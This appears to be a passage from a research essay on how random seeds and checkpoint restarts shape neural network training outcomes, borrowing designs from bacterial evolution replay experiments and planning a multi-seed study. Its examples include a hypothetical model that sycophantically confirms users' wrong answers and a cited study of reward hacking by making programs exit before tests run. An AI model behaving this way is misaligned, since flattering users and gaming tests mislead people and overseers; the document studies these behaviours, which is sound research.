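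In their main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and changed the network's weights at different points in training. Some changes were in the direction of one extra training step and others were in random directions. They measured the size of each change relative to the size of the initial weights. At the start of training, a change of only 0.01 per cent led to a large loss barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training, or about 125 steps. Halfway through, only changes as large as about 10 per cent still produced a barrier.

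The divergence would be easy to miss in an ordinary comparison, because test accuracy stayed between 88 and 90 per cent in all the training set-ups.

A barrier alone does not prove that two networks compute different functions. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, computes abx and is meant to return its input x. It does this perfectly when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 0 and the output is always 0, so there is a barrier even though the two networks behave identically. Swapping neurons can have the same effect in larger networks.

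Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, but the barriers did not shrink. The matching method may have missed a better order, but it does reduce barriers between networks with different initial weights, so Kwok and colleagues think real differences in function are more likely. The copies' internal responses to the same images had also diverged, and diverged more after earlier and larger changes.

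A network's sensitivity depended on its training set-up. Many training schedules begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training made the network more stable, as did using larger batches. Weight decay and the training method Adam made it less stable. The most stable single variant was a network with 8 layers instead of 20 but twice the width. Because width and depth changed together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of width. Combining this network with the longer warm-up improved stability further, but changes at the very start of training still produced barriers.

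### When more pre-training reduces stability

Pre-trained networks were generally far more stable than networks with random weights. For image classifiers, fine-tuning became more stable as pre-training went on. It was also more stable when moving from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to CIFAR-10 than in the reverse direction.

Language models did not always follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps on five language tasks. The final checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of them: judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and judging whether one statement follows from another. Longer pre-training also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on school mathematics problems.

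Kwok and colleagues suggest that the final BERT checkpoint may have become too specialised in its pre-training text. They see a hint of this in its lower accuracy on the two tasks before fine-tuning. On the question task, for example, it scored 44 per cent, against 52 and 54 for the earlier checkpoints. But guessing gives about 50 per cent, so none of the three could really do the task yet. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate, at 91 per cent against 89 and 84, so a less stable starting point can still lead to a better network.

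### Distance between end points and the chance of an outcome

Splitting and perturbation experiments measure how far apart two end points are, whereas the citrate replays measured the share of restarts from each starting point that evolved a trait the researchers had chosen in advance. A distance cannot replace this probability, because twenty copies of a network could end in separate regions and all solve a task, while copies in the same region could still differ in some behaviour that accuracy does not measure.

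No published study appears to have fully adapted the citrate replays to neural networks by continuing one training run many times from each of several checkpoints. Two studies from 2026 each include part of this design.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, started many runs from each of a series of checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each run trained the model on arithmetic word problems for 500 steps using reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some runs rewarded correct answers, while others rewarded answers by the equivalent of a coin toss, regardless of whether they were correct.

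Random rewards rarely helped models restarted from pre-training checkpoints, and none of those 200 runs ended with an accuracy of 50 per cent or more. Fifteen of 96 randomly rewarded runs reached that level when they started from checkpoints in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. However, all 15 fall below 50 per cent under a stricter rule for extracting the answer from the model's text.

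In this study, Mao and colleagues formally define two probabilities that are very close to potentiation. The first is the probability that a run from a given checkpoint reaches a target score within a fixed number of steps, and the second is the probability that it is at or above the target at the end. The second can be lower because a run can reach the target and then fall back below it.

Their results also resemble the potentiation curve in one respect. Two checkpoints both had an accuracy of 3.5 per cent, but after training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 per cent. Accuracy before that training did not indicate the difference in potential, just as fitness did not in the evolving programs.

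The changes during mid-training are harder to interpret. At the first mid-training checkpoint, four of eight randomly rewarded runs ended with accuracy between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. At some later checkpoints, random rewards lowered accuracy on average. Four successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success probability anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. Even if all twelve mid-training checkpoints had the same chance of success, 15 in 96, at least one would show four or more successes about a quarter of the time.

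These runs differ from a replay mainly because they began a new kind of training instead of continuing OLMo-2's original training. In this respect, the experiment is closer to reviving LTEE clones from different generations and moving them all to a new medium.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, continued the original training and measured how often models admitted their failures. The models had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of problems solved ranged from 34 to 49 per cent, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent.

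To see whether such differences could arise late, the team restored the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and changed only the randomness in the answers the model generated after that. In the most variable of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11 to 88 per cent. The median standard deviation across the tests was 10 percentage points, compared with 18.5 among the 20 full runs. If the restarted runs are typical, chance in the second half of training accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variance (0.10² / 0.185² ≈ 0.29).

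A run's rank at step 150 also hardly predicted its final rank (correlation 0.14). The image classifiers, by contrast, had settled on a region within the first fifth of training, but that result comes from a different kind of training and a different measure.

These restarts begin at step 150, so they give only one point on a potentiation curve. Finding when a high or low admission rate became likely would require restarts from earlier and later steps.

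Rounding errors had effects similar to those of the single changed weight. Feng and colleagues trained networks with the same seed and data but grouped the calculations in each step in six different ways. The results would be identical in exact arithmetic, but tiny differences in rounding led to admission rates from 19 to 85 per cent.

Admitting failure seems to vary across runs because the reward does little to constrain it. Feng and colleagues found a similar spread for the polite phrase "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at step 300. Similarly, populations in the evolution experiments converged in fitness on maltose but kept their differences in cell size.

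Other studies examine intermediate states without estimating what would follow from them. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded statistics of the weights in 40 runs per task and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into states. When the task was adding two numbers modulo 113, some runs went almost straight to the final state. Others passed through optional states and took longer, so Hu and colleagues called these states detours. Because they did not restart training from these states, it is unclear whether detours slow runs down or whether runs that are already slow are more likely to enter them. Restarts from just before and just after the paths split could distinguish the two.

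Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, include a checkpoint replay of a single run, but note that it does not estimate how often the intermediate states remain usable. In their main experiments, networks learn one rule for updating every cell in a grid until a picture appears. All 30 networks in one comparison reproduced the picture after 96 updates. After 4,096 updates, eight of the ten that had always started training from a single cell had lost it, but none of the 20 that had also trained on partly or fully formed pictures had. Training history therefore made a difference that the similar scores at 96 updates did not show.

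### Crossing pre-training seeds with fine-tuning seeds

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) made two-phase experiments practical for BERT by releasing 25 models with the same architecture and training procedure but different initial weights and data orders. Researchers can fine-tune each with several seeds, whereas McCoy, Min and Linzen had started all their runs from a single pre-trained model.

The variance model for bacteria is nested, because each replicate population has its own mutations. With networks, a researcher can use the same fine-tuning seeds for every pre-trained model, so that each seed produces the same order of examples every time. This makes the design crossed:

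y_ij = μ + p_i + f_j + r_ij

Here y_ij is the score of pre-trained model i after fine-tuning with seed j, and μ is the overall mean. The term p_i is the effect of the pre-training seed, f_j is the effect of the fine-tuning seed, and r_ij is the effect of the particular combination. An invented example shows why this last term matters:

| | Fine-tuning seed 1 | Fine-tuning seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed A | 80% | 84% |
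| Pre-training seed B | 84% | 80% |

Every row and column averages 82 per cent, so neither seed has an effect of its own. All the variation comes from the combination of seeds, because the order of examples that suits model A does not suit model B. This interaction resembles epistasis. A nested analysis would attribute the same variation to chance.

The release also includes a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for results that rest on several pre-training seeds. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these values indicates the result's uncertainty. The number of pre-trained models limits the precision, just as the number of ancestors does in the bacterial experiments. If the models' average scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their variance runs from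 about 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate with 25 models, but from about 0.4 to 8.3 times with five.

More recent work has crossed histories with other factors. Mao and colleagues took two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, and had each generate a set of answers. They assigned random rewards to both sets and trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs per combination:

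| Source of the answers | Mean gain, pre-training checkpoint | Mean gain, mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from both sets of answers, so answer quality cannot fully explain the difference. The 16 runs show how much results vary by chance within each combination of checkpoint and answer set. But both checkpoints come from the same original run, so the experiment has no replicate histories, and another model might respond differently at the same two stages.

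Feng and colleagues also varied the earlier history. They tested a penalty that discourages a model from drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. From ten states reached with the penalty, continuations that kept it varied about half as much in admission rate as continuations without it (ratio 0.47). When they introduced the penalty only at the halfway point, the reduction was not statistically clear. They conclude that the effect depends on history, but a clear result in one experiment and an unclear one in another do not establish that the two effects differ. Comparing the effects directly would test whether they do.

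### Does a record of the past improve predictions?

A complete checkpoint contains everything from a network's past that can affect its later training, so two networks in the same state would respond identically to the same future data and random choices, whatever their histories. A record of the past can therefore improve predictions only when measurements of the present state are incomplete. In the antibiotic experiments, for example, knowing which generation a clone came from would have helped predict how much resistance it evolved, even where its initial susceptibility did not.

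Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested whether a record of training adds predictive information to detailed measurements of a network's current state. They trained small networks on 12 short tasks and then on one common task. For 12 networks, the same three tasks recurred; for another 12, every task was new; and for a third 12, the tasks alternated between resembling and opposing the common task. Six more networks served as controls, for a total of 42 histories.

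At four checkpoints during the common task, Hofmann and Mäder copied each network, trained the copy on a new task for 100 steps, and recorded how much its loss fell on average over these steps. One model predicted this response from 748 measurements of the current network, such as its losses, the size of its weights and its activity. A second model also received a short numerical summary of the training history. Before seeing the results, they decided that the summary would need to reduce the prediction error by at least 10 per cent.

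The error was 21.4 per cent higher with the summary, with a 90 per cent interval from 8.1 per cent lower to 91.9 per cent higher. A more flexible model of the history fitted the training data more closely but predicted new cases less well, a sign of overfitting. A simpler, more constrained summary made almost no difference.

This is weak evidence that history adds nothing. The test used only six histories, and Hofmann and Mäder estimate that they would need 195 to 276 to detect a 10 per cent improvement reliably. All 12 networks in each group also shared one sequence of tasks, so there were only three different sequences.

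They checked whether the 100-step test could detect known differences between networks. It failed two checks at first but passed them after they used a stronger manipulation and averaged repeated measurements. In the control networks, which periodically had some of their neurons reset, the test clearly detected a reset immediately afterwards but not 100 or 200 steps later.

A second experiment tested predictions of a more distant outcome, the final error of a run. Hofmann and Mäder trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs. After 12 epochs, a model that used the history so far predicted final error 30.3 per cent more accurately than assuming that the current error would stay the same. Some of this advantage came from better use of current information, since the history model was only 13.1 per cent more accurate than a model with several current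 measurements. After 48 epochs, the history model was no longer detectably better than assuming no change in error.

Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps predict the outcome only while the current state predicts it poorly. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in networks and tasks as well as in prediction horizon. Testing it would require predictions at several horizons for the same networks.

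## Designing a multi-seed study on the biological model

Suppose researchers fine-tune a language model on arithmetic questions from 12 seeds. Each seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small set of new weights added to the pre-trained model. In each example, a user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. Afterwards, 11 of the models still correct users who propose wrong answers, but one agrees with them. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately produced this form of sycophancy with questions about greatest common divisors. The 12 runs here are hypothetical. This example illustrates what it would take to learn how often such training makes a model sycophantic, when that outcome becomes likely, and why.

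### Estimating the frequency

If one model in 12 is sycophantic, the observed frequency is 8.3 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. A few more runs would not resolve this uncertainty. If the true frequency is 1 in 12, there is a 65 per cent chance that none of five new models will be sycophantic ((11/12)⁵ ≈ 0.65), and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires 35 runs. If the true frequency is 2 per cent, it requires 149 runs. Even if three of 35 new models are sycophantic, the interval is still about 2 to 23 per cent.

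The original 12 runs should not count towards this estimate, because the researchers chose the behaviour after seeing them. Suppose they would have followed up any of 20 odd behaviours, each of which occurs independently in 1 per cent of runs. There is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 would appear in 12 runs, and its frequency would then probably look like 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 100. Ferguson and Lalejini call this kind of choice, as with the citrate users, opportunistic, and contrast it with evolving populations specifically to replay them. Researchers can replay a run chosen opportunistically, but they need new runs to estimate the behaviour's frequency.

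Before training the new models, the researchers should define sycophancy, for example as confirming at least half of 200 wrong answers. They should also record the share of wrong answers that each model confirms, because a cut-off can make a continuous range look like two groups. They should include every run in the analysis. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the initial training had failed to produce the unwanted behaviour. That suited their study of how further training changes such behaviour, but a study of how often the behaviour arises must count those runs.

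A model that lacks the behaviour may also just be slow to develop it. Naomi Saphra describes a similar problem in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She and her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into distinct clusters. They suspected that training had trapped each model in its cluster, but the models in one cluster might just have been at an earlier stage. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more tightly connected to it over time, although some other models moved to the better cluster. In the sycophancy study, training a few of the models for longer could help show whether they are just slow to develop the behaviour.

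### Restarting the sycophantic run

The researchers should first repeat the sycophantic run from its own seed. If the behaviour does not return, rounding differences in the hardware were probably enough to change the outcome, and every restart will include that source of chance.

Researchers can then restart the run 20 times from each of nine evenly spaced checkpoints, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through training, with a new data order each time. A restart from the 10 per cent checkpoint takes 0.9 of the compute of a full run and one from the 90 per cent checkpoint takes 0.1, so the whole set takes the compute of 20 × (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 90 full runs.

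Twenty restarts give only a rough estimate of potentiation. If 10 of the 20 become sycophantic, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 27 to 73 per cent. A rise from 2 to 8 sycophantic restarts between neighbouring checkpoints would not be statistically significant (P = 0.065 in Fisher's exact test), though a rise from 2 to 9 would be (P = 0.03). Because there are eight pairs of neighbours to compare, even a significant largest rise could be due to chance. If the largest rise falls between the 40 and 50 per cent checkpoints, 20 new restarts from each would test it, using as much compute as 22 more full runs.

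Successive narrowing takes less compute. Twenty restarts from the halfway point take as much as 10 full runs. If the main change seems to come later, restarts from 75 and then 87.5 per cent bring the total to 17.5. If it seems to come earlier, restarts from 25 and then 12.5 per cent bring the total to 42.5. Three halvings place the change within an eighth of the training period, almost as precisely as the nine checkpoints do. However, they can miss a probability that rises and falls between two starting points, as in the replays of evolving programs. The savings don't justify that risk when each run takes only an hour or two.

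All of these restarts share the new weights' starting values, which differed among the original 12 runs. Another 20 restarts from the beginning, with the same starting values but new data orders, would show whether those values had already made sycophancy likely. A checkpoint from which about half the restarts become sycophantic is also useful for studying the mechanism, because it gives roughly ten sycophantic and ten non-sycophantic models that share the same training up to that checkpoint.

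### Controls and interventions

The share of restarts that become sycophantic has to reach 100 per cent by the end of the sycophantic run and zero by the end of the other 11. Averaged over many runs, the share should be the same at every checkpoint and equal the overall frequency of sycophancy. Restarts of ordinary runs therefore test the procedure. If they often become sycophantic, either the behaviour is more common than 1 in 12 or restarting is somehow causing it. They can also show whether an ordinary run once had a good chance of becoming sycophantic and later lost it. Twenty restarts from each of three checkpoints in two ordinary runs, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of training, take as much compute as 60 full runs.

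Suppose the large rise falls between the 40 and 50 per cent checkpoints, and the batches in this interval happened to contain many users who sounded very confident. This is only a correlation. Saphra notes in The Gradient that causal claims require interventions, just as researchers deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics to study resistance. An engineered replay would start 40 runs from the 40 per cent checkpoint, 20 with those examples in place and 20 with them moved to the end of training. If the examples are responsible, adding them to ordinary runs at the same point should also make sycophancy more common in those runs.

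When the suspected cause is a change in the weights, researchers can sometimes transplant it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without a training signal for replies to check, then restored the signal. They isolated the part of the weight change that came from the restored signal and added it to other checkpoints of the same run, with no further training. In their smallest models, this raised the probability placed on legal replies at later checkpoints from 0.33–0.37 to 0.61–0.62. The citrate researchers did something similar with *citT* when they moved a mutation into another strain.

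The training set-up can also affect how much runs vary between seeds. Hu and colleagues found that 40 image classifiers trained from different seeds all passed through the same sequence of states. When they removed batch normalisation and residual connections, two standard features that stabilise training, the runs began to vary. In tasks where runs had varied, such as modular addition, stabilising changes made training less sensitive to the seed. A frequency of 1 in 12 is therefore specific to the architecture and training settings used.

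The full programme comes to about 250 runs:

| Step | Purpose | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sycophantic run | Check that the outcome is reproducible | 1 |
| Train from 35 new seeds | Estimate the frequency | 35 |
| Restart 20 times from the beginning | Test the starting values | 20 |
| Restart 20 times from each of nine checkpoints | Find when sycophancy became likely | 90 |
| Repeat the restarts on both sides of the largest rise | Rule out luck | 22 |
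| Restart two ordinary runs from three checkpoints | Provide controls | 60 |
| Restart with and without the suspected cause | Test the cause | 24 |

Using three halvings instead of nine checkpoints would reduce the total to between about 180 and 205.

### The run as the unit of analysis

This programme produces several hundred models but few independent histories. The 180 restarts from the nine checkpoints all share the beginning of one run, so they can show when that run became likely to end in sycophancy, but not whether sycophancy usually arises the same way. A general claim would require several runs that became sycophantic independently. At a rate of 1 in 12, the researchers would have to train about 60 models to get five such runs. Marosi and Antal had the same problem with 312 restarts from 27 original runs. Their statistical model gave each original run its own baseline, so that restarts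 from one run counted as related measurements.

Successive checkpoints of one run are not replicates either. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, only the spread between independent runs can determine how many seeds a comparison needs. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each of two groups is:

n = 2 [(z₁ + z₂) σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference or 1.28 for a 90 per cent chance. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and an 80 per cent chance of detection, researchers need 16 runs per group to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain.

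In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared several training datasets and recipes for making language models reason in Greek. Only late in the project did they train one configuration from three seeds. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, and this spread of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent probability would take about 11 seeds per group, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, but they didn't have the resources to run either number.

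Even those numbers are very uncertain, because they are based on only three runs. The 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per group. Two of the scores were almost equal and the third was far lower, so the spread may also reflect an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. In that case, the researchers should instead estimate how often runs fail. Some other measures hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. But the share of answers that did not follow the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

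Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend planning from the upper end of the interval for a pilot study's variance, which makes it less likely that the main study will be too small. They also show how many runs it takes to establish that two methods perform equally well. An earlier study had compared two image-detection methods with two runs each, which would have given it only about a 3 per cent chance of establishing that the true difference was below 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An 80 per cent chance would require 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical, and a larger set of test images cannot substitute for the additional runs.

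The choice of unit can also change how strong a result appears. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Before the models learned to cheat, they trained some of them on documents that portrayed reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to stop it from leading to broader misbehaviour. Those models ended up behaving worse than models not trained on the documents. The main chart's error bars were calculated from evaluation samples pooled across runs, which can understate the variation between runs. Jose and Stastny therefore also reduced each run to a single score.

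The four runs with the documents all scored higher (0.37 to 0.55) than the five runs without them (0.25 to 0.36). A permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences from every possible way of dividing the nine scores into groups of four and five. There are 126 ways, so the test gave the lowest P value possible, 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 ways and the lowest possible two-sided P value is 0.1, so a study of that size could not reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test, however large the effect.

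Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found an effect that changed sign between seeds. They trained a model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation, and tested whether its written reasoning influenced the decision. They measured how much more often the model kept its decision when given the first half of its reasoning than when given irrelevant text of the same length. In three runs with the same reward, the difference was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant when they treated the test conversations as the replicates (P = 0.020, 0.0015 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷). With the runs as replicates, the mean is 0.029 and the 95 per cent interval is about −0.20 to +0.26, so the three runs do not establish the direction of the effect.

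### Where the analogy fails

Saphra, a prominent advocate of studying networks through their history, co-wrote the papers by Hu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts a line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to say that nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. But she acknowledges in her 2023 essay that this method is not literally biological evolution. Some of the differences affect what a replay can show.

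Many mutations arise at once in an LTEE population, and several lineages can compete or coexist in one flask. A training run has a single set of weights, updated one step at a time, so it has no counterpart to the less fit lineage that later overtook its rivals, or to the Cit− cells that lived alongside the citrate users. A promising type can also persist in a population at low frequency for hundreds of generations, but when a network moves away from a promising state, no copy of that state remains unless someone saved a checkpoint.

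Mutations occur whether or not they help the cell, whereas each training step is meant to reduce the error. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) nevertheless describes deep learning as two nested evolutionary searches, one over weights and one over training settings. The description fits the search over settings, in which researchers try variants and keep the best. It fits the search over weights less well, because the gradient of the error largely determines each change before any variants are tried.

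If mutations in the same gene appear in more populations than random mutation would produce, biologists can infer that those mutations were probably beneficial. Agreement between neural networks trained on the same data is weaker evidence that a shared structure is useful, because the networks receive similar updates from the start. Saphra gives the example of neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from forming during training improves the network's performance, even though they look important. She compares such structures to vestigial organs.

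Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution, because it selects among answers that the model has already produced. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a proof that one model of reinforcement learning, in the limit of continuous time, follows the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness, so variants that do better than average become more common. The shares stay the same if all variants are equally fit. Similarly, Mendi and Bent found that the model learned nothing from a prompt when every sampled answer to it earned the same reward. This was initially true of about 15 in every 16 groups of answers.

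Mutations are easier to separate than weight changes. Ferguson could test the mutations in a decisive step one by one, but a training update usually changes a very large number of weights slightly, so a network's potentiation curve might rise smoothly, with no single event to find. LTEE populations also get the same medium every day, whereas many training schedules reduce the learning rate over time. A late restart might therefore preserve an outcome either because the weights have settled on it or because the steps have become too small to change it. Restarting an early checkpoint with the late learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

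Unlike genes, neurons have no fixed identity, so networks with different initial weights are hard to compare part by part. Restarting from one checkpoint reduces this problem because the copies begin with the same neurons, although further training may still change what a neuron does.

*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) applies evolution at a different level, treating the field's algorithms as the evolving population and their source code as the inherited material. That comparison may explain why some methods spread, but not how two runs of one program come to differ. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) works at the level of a single network. It compares weights to genes and tests whether ideas about how populations adapt to changing conditions still hold in networks. This seems the better use of the analogy, since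 an experiment can show where it fails.

### What networks make easier

Researchers can vary the initial weights, the data order and the hardware noise separately. Combining six sets of initial weights with six data orders makes 36 runs, about as many as the 35 in the frequency estimate, and would show whether the sycophantic models share initial weights or a data order. But these runs are not independent. If sycophancy depended entirely on the initial weights, the design would provide only six chances to see it and would miss a 1-in-12 outcome 59 per cent of the time. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) similarly notes that errors in its own experiment may be correlated because different configurations used the same data streams. It is better to estimate the frequency with independent runs first, then combine initial weights and data orders to look for the source.

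Researchers can also sometimes repeat a run exactly. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), one seed scored 30.3 while two others scored 16.2 and 17.1. Repeating the first seed three weeks later gave the same score, even though the code had changed. However, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says exact determinism on graphics processors is often impractical and advises researchers to plan for variation between seeds instead.

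Restarting from an incomplete checkpoint requires extra steps to rebuild the missing training state. Marosi and Antal used 50 steps before each restart to rebuild the running averages that their training method uses. When restarted from the most advanced checkpoints, their chess models learned to respond to check with at most 0.10 to 0.78 per cent of the data they would have needed from scratch. Counting the 50 steps raises this to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent. Saving the full training state from the beginning is therefore worthwhile when the restarts are short.

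### Large models

The computing time a multi-seed study needs depends mainly on the kind of training. Mendi and Bent's reinforcement-learning runs took two to three hours each on one graphics processor, so 250 similar runs would take three to five weeks on that processor. Training a large model from scratch takes much more. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) calls repeating every model at every size computationally prohibitive and uses three seeds only at a small scale. Africa and Mani trained models of up to 20 billion parameters from five seeds but those with 70 billion from just one. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that outside researchers rarely see even the intermediate checkpoints of a company's model, let alone a second run.

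Small models can help if their results carry over to larger ones, and some evidence suggests they do. Marosi and Antal measured how much removing part of the training signal delayed a skill in language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Those measurements predicted the delays for six skills in a 7-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 0.058 nats (the unit of loss). The predictions also used the progress of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full signal, so they still required a large run. They were predictions of a treatment's average effect, which may carry over better than the frequency of a rare outcome.

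Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence that the frequency of an outcome in small models does not simply transfer to large ones. In their addition task, the share of successful seeds changed with size, and single-layer networks never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide they were. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size, although the successful networks kept improving. An outcome that occurs in 1 of 12 seeds in a small model could therefore occur in none, or nearly all, of the seeds in a large one. Using the same seed at both sizes would not help, because the initial weights it produces at one size are not meaningfully related to those it produces at the other.

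Small models are more useful for finding a cause that a few large runs can then test. Suppose runs of a small model show that a change to the data raises the chance of sycophancy from 1 in 12 to 80 per cent. If the change works equally well in the large model, four large runs with it will produce at least three sycophantic models 82 per cent of the time. If it has no effect there and the chance is still 1 in 12, four runs will produce at least three sycophantic models only 0.2 per cent of the time.
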